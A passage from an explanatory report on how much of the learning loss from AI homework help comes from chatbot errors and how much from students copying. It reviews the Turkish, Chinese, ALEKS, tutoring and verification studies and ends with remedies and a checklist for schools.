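GPT Base's error rate should not have affected the GPT Tutor classes, because their tool had the correct solutions and rarely made mistakes. Yet the tutor's estimated effect on the exam was 8.6 points lower on problems where GPT Base always made logical errors, and 9.5 points higher where it always made arithmetic errors. Some of these differences must therefore come from the kinds of problem that GPT-4 got wrong, or from chance. If we subtract the tutor's estimates from GPT Base's, the errors account for none of the exam loss. This correction is uncertain, because hints may work better on some kinds of problem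 than on others.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch", and that this explains the loss better than the chatbot's errors do. Logical errors clearly lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. Bastani and colleagues expected students to catch more arithmetic errors than logical ones, since students know arithmetic relatively well, but both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts. This suggests that students copied answers without following the working.

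The chat records support this explanation. In the last session, the most common opening messages to GPT Base were requests for the answer (36%) and pasted-in questions (26%). The most common opening message to GPT Tutor by then was an attempted answer (24%).

The evidence against a large effect of errors is still weaker than the trial's main results. The researchers did not randomly choose which problems GPT Base got wrong. They also estimated its error rates from ten new replies per problem, not from the answers students saw, and such imprecise estimates tend to make the effect of errors look smaller.

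### Hints and correct solutions came together

GPT Tutor was accurate and did little or no harm, but it differed from GPT Base in two ways at once, so its results don't settle whether the harm came from wrong answers or from copying.

| | No solution supplied | Correct solution supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full answers | GPT Base | Not tested |
| Gives only hints | Not tested | GPT Tutor |

Either change could have prevented the loss. Testing a chatbot that gave full, correct answers would measure the harm from copying alone, because its students' exam score would be C. Researchers could also test whether students still benefit from a chatbot that gives hints without having the solution, when some of those hints are wrong. Some of the AI-written hints in a Berkeley study, described in the next section, were wrong.

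The tutor also differed in having a list of common mistakes, with instructions for responding to particular errors, such as giving the wrong slope for a line. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better feedback, rather than from its accuracy or its refusal to give answers.

### Exam scores after months of AI homework in China

The researchers gave the Turkish students a tool to use for four lessons. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied what happened when students chose their own tools and used them for months or years. Their study, published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research as discussion paper DP21577, covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China.

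In June 2025 the students reported when they had started using generative AI, and about 80% had done so. The researchers matched these dates with 30 months of homework and exam records in up to nine subjects. For students who started in a given month, they calculated

effect = (change in starters' scores) − (change in never-users' scores over the same months)

If starters' scores fell from 100 to 80 while never-users' scores stayed at 100, the estimated effect would be −20. This is a causal effect only if the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI. The groups did have almost identical scores before the starters began using AI.

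Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly closed-book exam scores were 20% lower. Time spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower on high school entrance exams and 18% lower on college entrance exams. The evidence for those two figures is weaker, because the researchers had only one or two entrance-exam results per student.

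The study did not vary or record the tools' accuracy, but several findings suggest that most of the harm came from copying. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than nearly all non-users. They got high homework marks, in line with the accuracy of AI tools on similar questions, but very low exam marks. Students who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment had exam scores similar to those of non-users who took the same time. If the tools' errors alone had done much damage, these slower users should have scored lower too, unless they were better at catching the errors.

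A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese models answered about 90% of school practice questions correctly. If the other 10% were wrong, and students got no marks on the matching exam questions, exam scores would fall by 10%, or half the measured loss, assuming the errors were spread evenly. The effect of wrong answers could be larger, because models did worse on college entrance questions in 2023 and a misunderstanding in one topic can lead to mistakes in the next.

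The loss also shrank as AI tools improved. The effect after five months of use was about −25% in early 2023 and −16% in June 2025. If better accuracy explained the whole change, it would account for 9 of the original 25 points. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were adapting to the technology, in which case better accuracy would account for fewer than 9 points.

The study's main weakness is that students decided when to start using AI. A student who loses interest in school might take up AI and stop studying in the same month. The researchers reply that scores almost never fell by 20% in six months among non-users, and only five students in their sample had such a fall. But AI saved students only 5% to 6% of their weekly study time on homework, which seems too little to explain the whole loss. The researchers think students probably handed other schoolwork to AI too.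 The starting dates also depend on students' memories, although teachers had told them to look up the date they registered their accounts.

### Word problems and graph problems on an American platform

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses 3.2 million learning records from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online maths platform. The records don't show who used AI, so the paper infers its use by comparing two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but this is harder with a problem that requires moving points on an interactive graph. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

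It fell by 26.9% among college students over the next eleven quarters, by 31.3% in high school and by 9.0% in middle school, with no clear change in grade 5. In a separate set of college placement tests, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% in unsupervised tests but did not change in supervised ones. A general improvement in reading or maths would have appeared in both kinds of test.

To measure learning, the researchers used 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had assigned at random in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60% right, a fall of that size would leave them getting about 53% right. The 95% interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%, so the loss could be very small.

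In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, so students who used AI were apparently getting more right answers than they would have found themselves. That makes it less likely that wrong answers during practice caused the loss in supervised tests, but it doesn't rule it out, because students can still learn some false methods from a tool that is right more often than they are.

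The time records and the test results came from different groups of students, so the study can't show that the students who rushed their practice later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Graph problems are also becoming a poorer comparison as AI models get better at reading images and operating a browser. If students now use AI on both kinds of problem, comparing the two will understate the effect.

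### Why AI tutors have had such different results

Recent trials don't show that AI tutors reliably improve learning, even though they should reduce copying. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, November 2026) describes two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. One followed 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona with access to Goblins, a maths site whose AI tutor gives step-by-step help. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The pupils were not randomly assigned, so those who used Goblins more may already have been keener on maths.

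The nonprofit that commissioned the study equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three extra months of learning. At that rate, the Chinese students' loss of 0.84 standard deviations in maths would equal nearly two years of learning, after less than a year of AI use. Such conversions don't carry over well from one test to another, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the size of the Chinese estimate.

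Liu's other study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, written with Sweet and colleagues, was a randomised trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. It assigned 30 instructors, who had 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant drew on course materials, and instructors could set it to teach directly or to act as a tutor. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

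Copying doesn't explain this result well. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only 15% of students in the study used the assistant. If all of them were in the half of classes that had it, about 30% of the students in those classes were users. For the users alone to lower the class average by 0.37 standard deviations, their own grades would have had to fall by more than 1.2 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. The assistant's wrong answers could have harmed students who never opened it only if classmates passed those answers on. Instructors may have changed their teaching, or the two groups of classes may have differed by chance because there were so few instructors.

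A tutor that withholds answers may also add little. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reports a large study in which access to Khanmigo did not improve maths performance beyond what pupils gained from Khan Academy practice alone. Similarly, in the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor avoided most of the loss but produced no measurable gain.

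Some experiments have found gains among students who studied with AI. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to study with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or with unrestricted access to the tutor. The researchers report that the tutor improved learning and did not make students read less carefully. The students were preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well, so they had little reason to copy.

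Students' reasons for using AI may affect their learning as much as the tool does. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI spent less time writing an essay and more time reading and searching for information. The researchers' model predicts that using AI as a tutor adds to knowledge, while having it write the essay removes the learning that writing would have produced. It also implies that students who value learning less are more likely to have AI do the work. The researchers warn that students with ordinary coursework may use AI to save time without spending that time learning.

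### Whether visible mistakes make students think

Wrong answers could in principle help students learn. Maths teachers sometimes show a class a solution with a deliberate mistake and ask pupils to find it, which makes them check each step and explain why one is wrong. By the same reasoning, students might stay more alert with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong than with a perfect one, which might encourage them to stop thinking.

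In the classroom exercise, the teacher tells pupils that there is a mistake, chooses one they can find, and explains the correction afterwards. A student doing homework usually gets no such warning or explanation, and the errors may be too hard for them to spot. In the planted-error experiment described earlier, learners whose chatbot made mistakes did far worse on practice problems than those whose chatbot made none. Fan and Chang's undergraduates got better at finding errors in AI reports, but only after repeated practice in class.

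The Turkish trial is the most direct test. Its estimates imply that on a practice problem where GPT Base always made a logical error, students using it would have scored about 9 points lower than the control group (36.2 − 44.8). If they had noticed the mistakes and solved the problems themselves, the two groups' scores should have been about the same, so they seem to have followed the wrong answers more often than they corrected them.

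Their exam results don't show a benefit either. If mistakes had made students think, GPT Base should have done less harm on exam problems whose practice versions it often got wrong. The estimates instead suggest more harm, at −2.9 points for logical errors and −9.9 for arithmetic ones. But the interval for logical errors includes gains of up to about 5 points, so a small benefit is possible. A few students may also have learned a lot from correcting mistakes while others learned false methods, and an average would hide both.

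The Chinese results also give little support to the argument that errors protect students by making them think. If errors did this, the loss should have grown as the tools improved, other things being equal, but it shrank.

Mistakes can also be useful because they may alert a teacher to copying. Among the Chinese AI users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks went with lower exam marks. A teacher has no obvious reason to step in when such a student hands in perfect homework, but might ask about an odd mistake. As tools get more accurate, teachers will need another way to find out who has done the work, such as a short closed-book quiz.

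### How much of the loss comes from errors

Of these studies, only the Turkish trial allows even a rough estimate of the share of the harm due to wrong answers. The direct calculation gives a little over a third, and the comparison with GPT Tutor gives about zero. A figure between the two is the most reasonable estimate, but the data can't exclude a much larger share. The other studies don't measure the share, but the Chinese students' high homework marks and the rise in correct answers on unsupervised ALEKS tests both suggest that AI answers were mostly right when learning suffered.

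Errors probably account for a smaller share of the loss with current tools, because GPT Base was wrong about half the time and the best models of late 2026 are wrong far less often on school maths. If a chatbot made logical errors on 5% of problems and no arithmetic errors, the trial's estimates imply that those errors would lower exam scores by about 0.15 points, while having full answers available would still lower them by 3.5 points. Errors would then account for about 4% of the loss. This assumes that students use both chatbots in the same way. They might copy more from a tool that is nearly always right, which would increase the loss despite the fewer errors.

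A better estimate would require the missing group C, whose chatbot gives full answers that are always correct. A trial like the Turkish one would need nearly five times as many classes to measure a difference as small as 2 points to within 2 points either way. Researchers could use fewer classes by planting errors in a random selection of each student's practice problems, then comparing that student's results on test questions that match the problems with and without errors. The test should also come later. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* waited a week before testing more than 6,000 middle-school pupils on practised and unpractised material, but it compared AI help with other help and did not vary the accuracy of the AI help.

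Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) cites a Stanford review that found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. For now, a school that replaces an inaccurate chatbot with an accurate one can expect better homework marks, but not a recovery in exam results unless students also do more of the work themselves.

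## Reducing the errors that reach students

A remedy has to lower either a tool's error rate or the share of its errors that students miss. Developers can lower the error rate by having the software answer each question several times or check its own work, and teachers can lower it by reading material before students get it. Warnings, shorter replies and lessons in checking are meant to help students notice more errors, and they work only if students act on them. Every remedy lets some errors through, so the right choice depends on which errors a tool makes.

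### How a majority vote works

Suppose a student sends the rectangle problem, whose answer is 20 cm, to a tool that uses majority vote. The software asks the model the question ten times, each time in a new conversation so that no reply affects the next. It then picks out the ten final answers:

20, 8, 20, 20, 18, 20, 21⅓, 20, 8, 20

Next, the software groups equivalent answers, such as "20 cm" and "L = 20", and counts the replies in each group. Six replies gave 20, two gave 8, one gave 18 and one gave 21⅓. The software keeps the largest group, choosing at random if two tie, and shows the student one worked solution from it.

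Four of the ten replies were wrong, but they were split among three different answers, so no wrong answer got more than two votes. The right answer, 20, didn't need a majority. It would have won with four votes if the other six replies had all been different. But the software compares only final answers, so the solution it shows can still contain a mistake in its steps.

### The Berkeley study of ChatGPT 3.5

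*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) is the best-known test of this method in education, though it is now mainly of historical interest. At the University of California, Berkeley, the researchers gave a December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5 textbook problems without figures, ten times each, and six undergraduates marked the replies.

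| Subject | Problems | Wrong with a single answer | Wrong after a vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

Taking the most common of ten answers removed nearly all the algebra errors, but about three of the 24 statistics problems stayed wrong because the most common answer was wrong. The samples were small, so even no errors in 24 problems gives a Wilson interval for the error rate that reaches almost 14%. The 2% figure, an average over the six markers, is less than one problem out of 15. The researchers also replaced any topic on which fewer than eight problems had a sound ChatGPT solution, so the results exclude the topics it handled worst.

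The study's learning results are also often cited, but they don't test the vote, because Bhandari checked ChatGPT's solutions by hand and the researchers dropped every problem with a faulty one. They then recruited adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The 274 people whose results they kept took a three-question test, practised on five problems and took the same test again. Scores rose by 17.0 percentage points among people who could see ChatGPT's solutions, 11.6 among those who could see hints written by human tutors, and 1.9 among those with no hints.

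Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between ChatGPT's solutions and no hints, but it could easily explain the gap between ChatGPT and the tutors. The ChatGPT group rose from 44% to 61%, but still finished below the tutor group, which rose from 53% to 65%. The ChatGPT group started lower partly because more of its members were assigned college algebra, the hardest topic. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* reports that these were paid adults, and that 120 of the roughly 400 recruits did not complete the work, so schoolchildren might use such hints much less. The results show that people can learn from correct AI solutions, but they are little evidence about a tool that sends out unchecked ones.

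### When the wrong answer wins the vote

A vote returns a model's most common answer, so it raises accuracy only on questions where that answer is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A vote over ten answers would be right only about 27% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.2 did about the drone and the boat when its reasoning mode was off, voting cannot correct it.

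On hard questions, having a model answer several times and taking its most common answer often lowers the chance of a right answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. This kind of voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. School homework is much easier for current models, so voting would seldom do as much harm there.

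A model's reasoning mode makes this problem both rarer and harder to cure. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how likely two wrong answers to the same problem are to match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer appears. In the rectangle example, the wrong answers were 8, 8, 18 and 21⅓. Only 8 appears more than once, so C is (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 3), or 17%. If all four had been 8, C would be 100%.

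Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, using eight answers per problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised C from 38% to 51% in the smaller model. C rose in all ten comparisons across five test sets. But reasoning also reduced errors. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

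On MATH-500, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. This raised the reasoning models' accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because they were already around 95% accurate. In the Berkeley study, voting removed nearly all of ChatGPT 3.5's algebra errors. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a likely explanation is that many of ChatGPT 3.5's errors varied between attempts, while a better model repeats a larger share of its remaining errors. If so, voting will probably remove a smaller share of a 2026 model's errors.

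More replies from the same model don't help with such errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied five models with downloadable weights. They could account for nearly all the agreement among wrong answers by assuming that each model favoured certain wrong answers to each question and that its replies were otherwise independent. They describe agreement as "graded evidence, not certification". Ten matching answers are a better sign than ten scattered ones, but they can all be wrong.

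Different models often make the same mistakes, which reduces the advantage that polling them should have in principle. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that, on average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one. Shared errors probably don't explain the whole shortfall, because the vote also gave the weakest model as much weight as the best.

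*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty of such a vote. It implies that N voters are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two voters' being right. If ρ is 0.5, ten voters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

### Solutions that pass every automatic review

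Software can also have a model check a finished solution for mistakes instead of comparing answers. This suits proofs, which have no single final answer to compare. A strict version runs several reviews and rejects the solution if any of them finds a mistake.

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, measured how far an AI reviewer's approval of a solution can be trusted. AI models answered university textbook problems, about three-quarters of which asked for a proof. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each solution eight times against a correct one. Qualified mathematicians then marked 600 of the solutions without seeing the reviews. They counted false statements, invalid steps and materially incomplete proofs as substantive errors, and ignored faults of style.

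| Reviews that found no error | Share of all solutions | Solutions with a substantive error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 96.4% |

Of the solutions that passed all eight reviews, 7.5% still contained a substantive error (95% interval 4.1% to 12.3%). The error rate was four times as high among solutions with a single objection. Accepting those as well would have raised the error rate among accepted solutions to about 11%.

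The table also shows that the later reviews added little for some errors. It implies that about half of all the solutions were faulty and that about 6% of the faulty ones passed all eight reviews. A single review passed between 14% and 31% of the faulty solutions, depending on how the approvals in the third row were distributed. If the eight reviews had missed errors independently, fewer than one faulty solution in 10,000 would have passed all eight. The reviews must therefore have tended to miss the same errors.

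However, 18.1% of the solutions the strict rule rejected were acceptable. A homework helper using this rule would hold back some correct solutions, and students would have to wait or go without. The figures would differ for another reviewer, another kind of problem or solutions from a better model. Luna had the highest error rate of the 13 models in the truss study described earlier, so a stronger reviewer might miss fewer errors. The mathematicians disagreed on about one in ten of the solutions that two of them marked, so a few of the errors may be matters of judgement.

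### Checks that bring in new information

A check can catch an error the model keeps repeating if the check uses something the model didn't use to get its answer. For arithmetic, the model can run code. A second model that exchanges messages with the first also helps to some extent, as the paired agents did on long multiplications. Giving the tool the teacher's solution, as the Turkish trial did with GPT Tutor, removes most of the risk that it will guide students towards a wrong answer.

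It may also help to tell the tool what students are allowed to assume. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes a feedback tool, running on o4-mini, that its developers tried on model solutions from a first-year course. Most of its comments were sound, and it found some real mistakes, mainly clerical ones. It also criticised correct steps, but the developers could largely prevent this by listing the results that a solution could use without proof.

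In mathematics the strictest check is a program that verifies each step by fixed rules. The program accepts only a formal language, so a model has to translate the student's sentences first and can introduce errors. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' written proofs this way, sometimes corrected a small mistake during translation, as in the silent correction of handwriting described earlier. The program then verified a step that the student had not written. LeanSide also translated the verified statement back into ordinary language, and several times students found their own mistake when they noticed that this version differed from what they had written. One student had left out a transpose (the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns), so the matrices in the step could not be multiplied.

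Accurate feedback can still fail if the student doesn't understand it. One student in the same study was sure that an expression had a value, rejected the system's correct objection and searched the web. The AI summary at the top of the results began "Yes, you can", and the student read no further. The student went back and read the rest, which confirmed the objection, only when prompted by a later message from LeanSide.

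Extra software can also help a chatbot follow a teacher's instructions. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned American college students to original versions of ten teacher-built bots or to versions that passed every reply through an added control layer. The layer cut the rate of asking too many questions at once from 27.7% to 1.1%, and of overloading students with information from 39.7% to 7.6%. Failures to follow the teacher's planned sequence fell less, from 43.9% to 32.2%. These changes make a tutor easier to work with, but they don't ensure that it marks answers correctly.

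### Shorter replies and warnings

When an error gets past the software, the student is the last person who can catch it. Li and colleagues found that learners reported few of a statistics chatbot's errors. In 2026, they then tested two changes to a chatbot's style in a quasi-experiment on a science and mathematics topic.

Shorter replies helped learners notice errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because two statements are easier to compare when less text separates them. But learners who got shorter replies did not consult other resources more often, and a student who doesn't know enough to spot a wrong formula still needs to look it up.

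The other chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from a chatbot need something to keep them engaged with the material.

If every reply sounds unsure, the warning doesn't help students tell which replies are wrong. It can make them more willing to reject any answer, so they are likely to reject more right ones too.

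A warning that appeared mainly on wrong answers would be more useful, but the tool needs a way to identify them. Althoubi found that the probability a model assigns to its own answer is an unreliable guide. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability was a sign of a right answer when reasoning was off, but of a wrong one when it was on. How much the model's eight answers varied was a better guide. This measure rated a right answer as more reliable than a wrong one 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tool that already asks a model the same question several times could therefore tell the student when the answers disagree, instead of showing only the one it selects. The student would still get no warning when the model repeats the same error.

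Students don't always respond to a warning by checking more. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, told some of 252 school students that their maths tutor might make mistakes. Those students asked for more hints than the others, although the tutor behaved identically for both groups. They may have been working more carefully, or relying more on the tutor they had been warned about. Teaching students to check answers is a more direct approach. Students who attended the workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) judged AI answers more accurately than those who did not.

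### A tutor who checks the material first

Everything in the last part leaves the checking to students. In *Verified, not generated*, Canh Thien Dang and An Nguyen of King's College London argue that this favours students who are already doing well. They define "judgement burden" as the expertise and effort a learner needs to separate usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. The burden depends on how much the quality of the output varies and who has to check it.

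Suppose two economics students receive the same AI summary, which contains one wrong definition. The stronger student notices that the definition contradicts the lecture and learns from the rest. The weaker student may learn the wrong definition, or distrust the summary and discard all of it. Checking takes knowledge, time and confidence, and weaker students usually have less of all three. If an expert tutor corrects the summary once, before they receive it, both students can study it without having to check it themselves.

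Dang and Nguyen tested this idea in a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25 the lecturer for the second half of the course uploaded slides and readings to NotebookLM, a Google tool that generates material from documents the user supplies. For each week it produced a ten-minute podcast, a list of common questions with answers, and a study guide with a quiz. A graduate teaching assistant whom the students knew from tutorials checked everything against the sources, making sure that definitions matched the slides, diagrams used the course's terms, examples were at the right level and the documents supported the quiz answers. When something was vague or off target, the teaching assistant changed the prompt or regenerated that part. Students received the material labelled "AI-generated and academically verified", with the teaching assistant's name.

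The first half of the course had no such material, and in 2023/24 neither half did. One exam covered both halves, with 50 marks for each, so Dang and Nguyen could compare the change in the second half with the change in the first, using 85 students from each year. The table shows how many students scored below 60% (30 out of 50) in each half. In Britain, 60% is the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, which many employers require.

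| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half (checked AI material in 2024/25) | 20 (23.5%) | 9 (10.6%) | −12.9 points |
| First half (no AI material) | 6 (7.1%) | 16 (18.8%) | +11.8 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 24.7 percentage points in the share of marks below the boundary. Nearly half of this effect comes from marks in the first half getting worse, so the estimate is right only if marks in the second half would have worsened by the same amount without the new material. Dang and Nguyen could not test that assumption because they had only one earlier year to compare with. They had some protection against a change in the exam, because the same examiner wrote the 2024/25 paper alongside the previous year's, before the AI material existed.

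The average mark followed the same pattern. It rose by 0.73 in the second half and fell by 1.61 in the first, for an estimated advantage of 2.34 marks out of 50. About three-quarters of that came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students. Without the five lowest scorers in the second half of 2023/24, the advantage drops to 1.56 marks, which chance could explain. The fall in marks below 60% is much less sensitive to the lowest scores, staying at about 20 points or more even without the eight lowest scorers. There was no clear effect at the 70% boundary for a first-class degree. Nobody failed the course in either year, so the study can't show whether checked material prevents failure.

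Students may also have shifted their revision time towards the second half. They all revised for both halves at once, so if the new podcasts drew them to the second half, its marks would rise and the first half's would fall without any overall gain in learning. This would produce the results in the table. But shifting time between the halves should also have weakened the link between students' marks in the two, and that link was, if anything, stronger than before. That change could be due to chance, however, and Dang and Nguyen do not rule the explanation out.

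Even if the material caused the whole effect, the checking may not have contributed to it. Students in the second half got podcasts, answers and quizzes that students in the first half lacked, and quizzes help people remember material whether AI or a person wrote them. To isolate the effect of checking, a researcher would give one group the tutor's corrected version and another the first draft, with everything else the same. If the judgement-burden argument is right, weaker students would gain less from the draft, or nothing. Dang and Nguyen propose that experiment but have not run it. They also don't report how many mistakes the assistant corrected, so the study doesn't show how many errors the checking kept from students.

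Interviews and feedback from 36 students offer some support for their explanation. Several said the label let them stop looking for mistakes and concentrate on the content. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (the graduate teaching assistant). Others said they continued to question the material. The interviewer took notes instead of recording, and the comments can't show which students' marks improved.

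The assistant estimated that producing and checking each week's set took about 30 minutes, or 2.5 hours in all. That is under two minutes per student, and a class of 300 would have needed no more staff time. Bhandari's hand checks in the Berkeley study took about 38 seconds per solution, so a person working at that rate could check 100 worked solutions in a little over an hour. In live chat, by contrast, the work grows with every conversation, as it did for the tutors who supervised LearnLM.

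A department that produces more AI material without adding time to check it may keep the label but check less carefully, and students who trust the label will look less closely. Dang and Nguyen recommend logging the time spent on each item and the changes made to it, so that the department can see when checking declines.

### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | What it can catch | What gets through | Who does the work | Measured effect |
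|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slips that vary between replies | Repeated errors and step errors | Software, at several times the computing cost | Elementary algebra errors cut from 25% to 0 in an old model (Pardos and Bhandari); about a quarter of errors removed on MATH-500 (Althoubi) |
| Several automatic reviews | Faults that at least one review finds | Faults that every review misses | Software | 7.5% of approved solutions still wrong (Fang and colleagues) |
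| Teacher's solution and list of allowed results | Wrong answers to set problems, some invented errors | Mistakes in the solution; valid methods it doesn't use may look wrong | Teacher, once per problem | No separate estimate |
| Shorter replies | Faulty logic | Errors that a student needs another source to spot | Student | More logical errors noticed (Li and colleagues) |
| Constant uncertainty | Any error, by making students warier | Errors that still look convincing | Student | Fewer wrong answers adopted, mixed effects on learning (Li and colleagues) |
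| Named tutor checks material | Whatever the tutor has the knowledge and time to spot | Errors in live chat | Tutor, once per item | 24.7 points fewer marks below 60%, extra material included (*Verified, not generated*) |

A school can find out which of these it needs with a fairly small test.

1. Decide what pupils will use the tool for. If they will ask it for solutions, run the 100-problem homework test described earlier. If they will ask it to check their work, run the feedback audit instead.

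2. Ask the tool each question it got wrong nine more times, in new conversations. Suppose it got 8 of the 100 wrong, and on 5 of those the same wrong answer came up most often. A vote could then correct at most the other 3, leaving an error rate of at least 5%. Repeat a few of the questions it got right as well, in case some of those answers were lucky.

3. Trace the repeated errors to their cause. For misread photographs, have pupils type the question or compare the tool's copy with the page. For faulty arithmetic, choose a tool that runs code. If the tool rejects valid methods, give it the solution and the results that pupils may assume. None of the automatic remedies is dependable for set-up errors, so teach pupils to test the answer against the wording of the problem.

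4. If the seller says that the tool checks its own answers, ask what share of the approved answers were still wrong and what share of right answers the check held back. The reply should name the model version and the type of problem.

5. Have a named member of staff check anything that a whole class will use, such as worked solutions and study guides, and log the changes. Spend lesson time on checking for the live conversations that no member of staff can read in advance.

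6. Keep the test problems and run them again when the company changes the model, because the new version may make different errors and need a different remedy.
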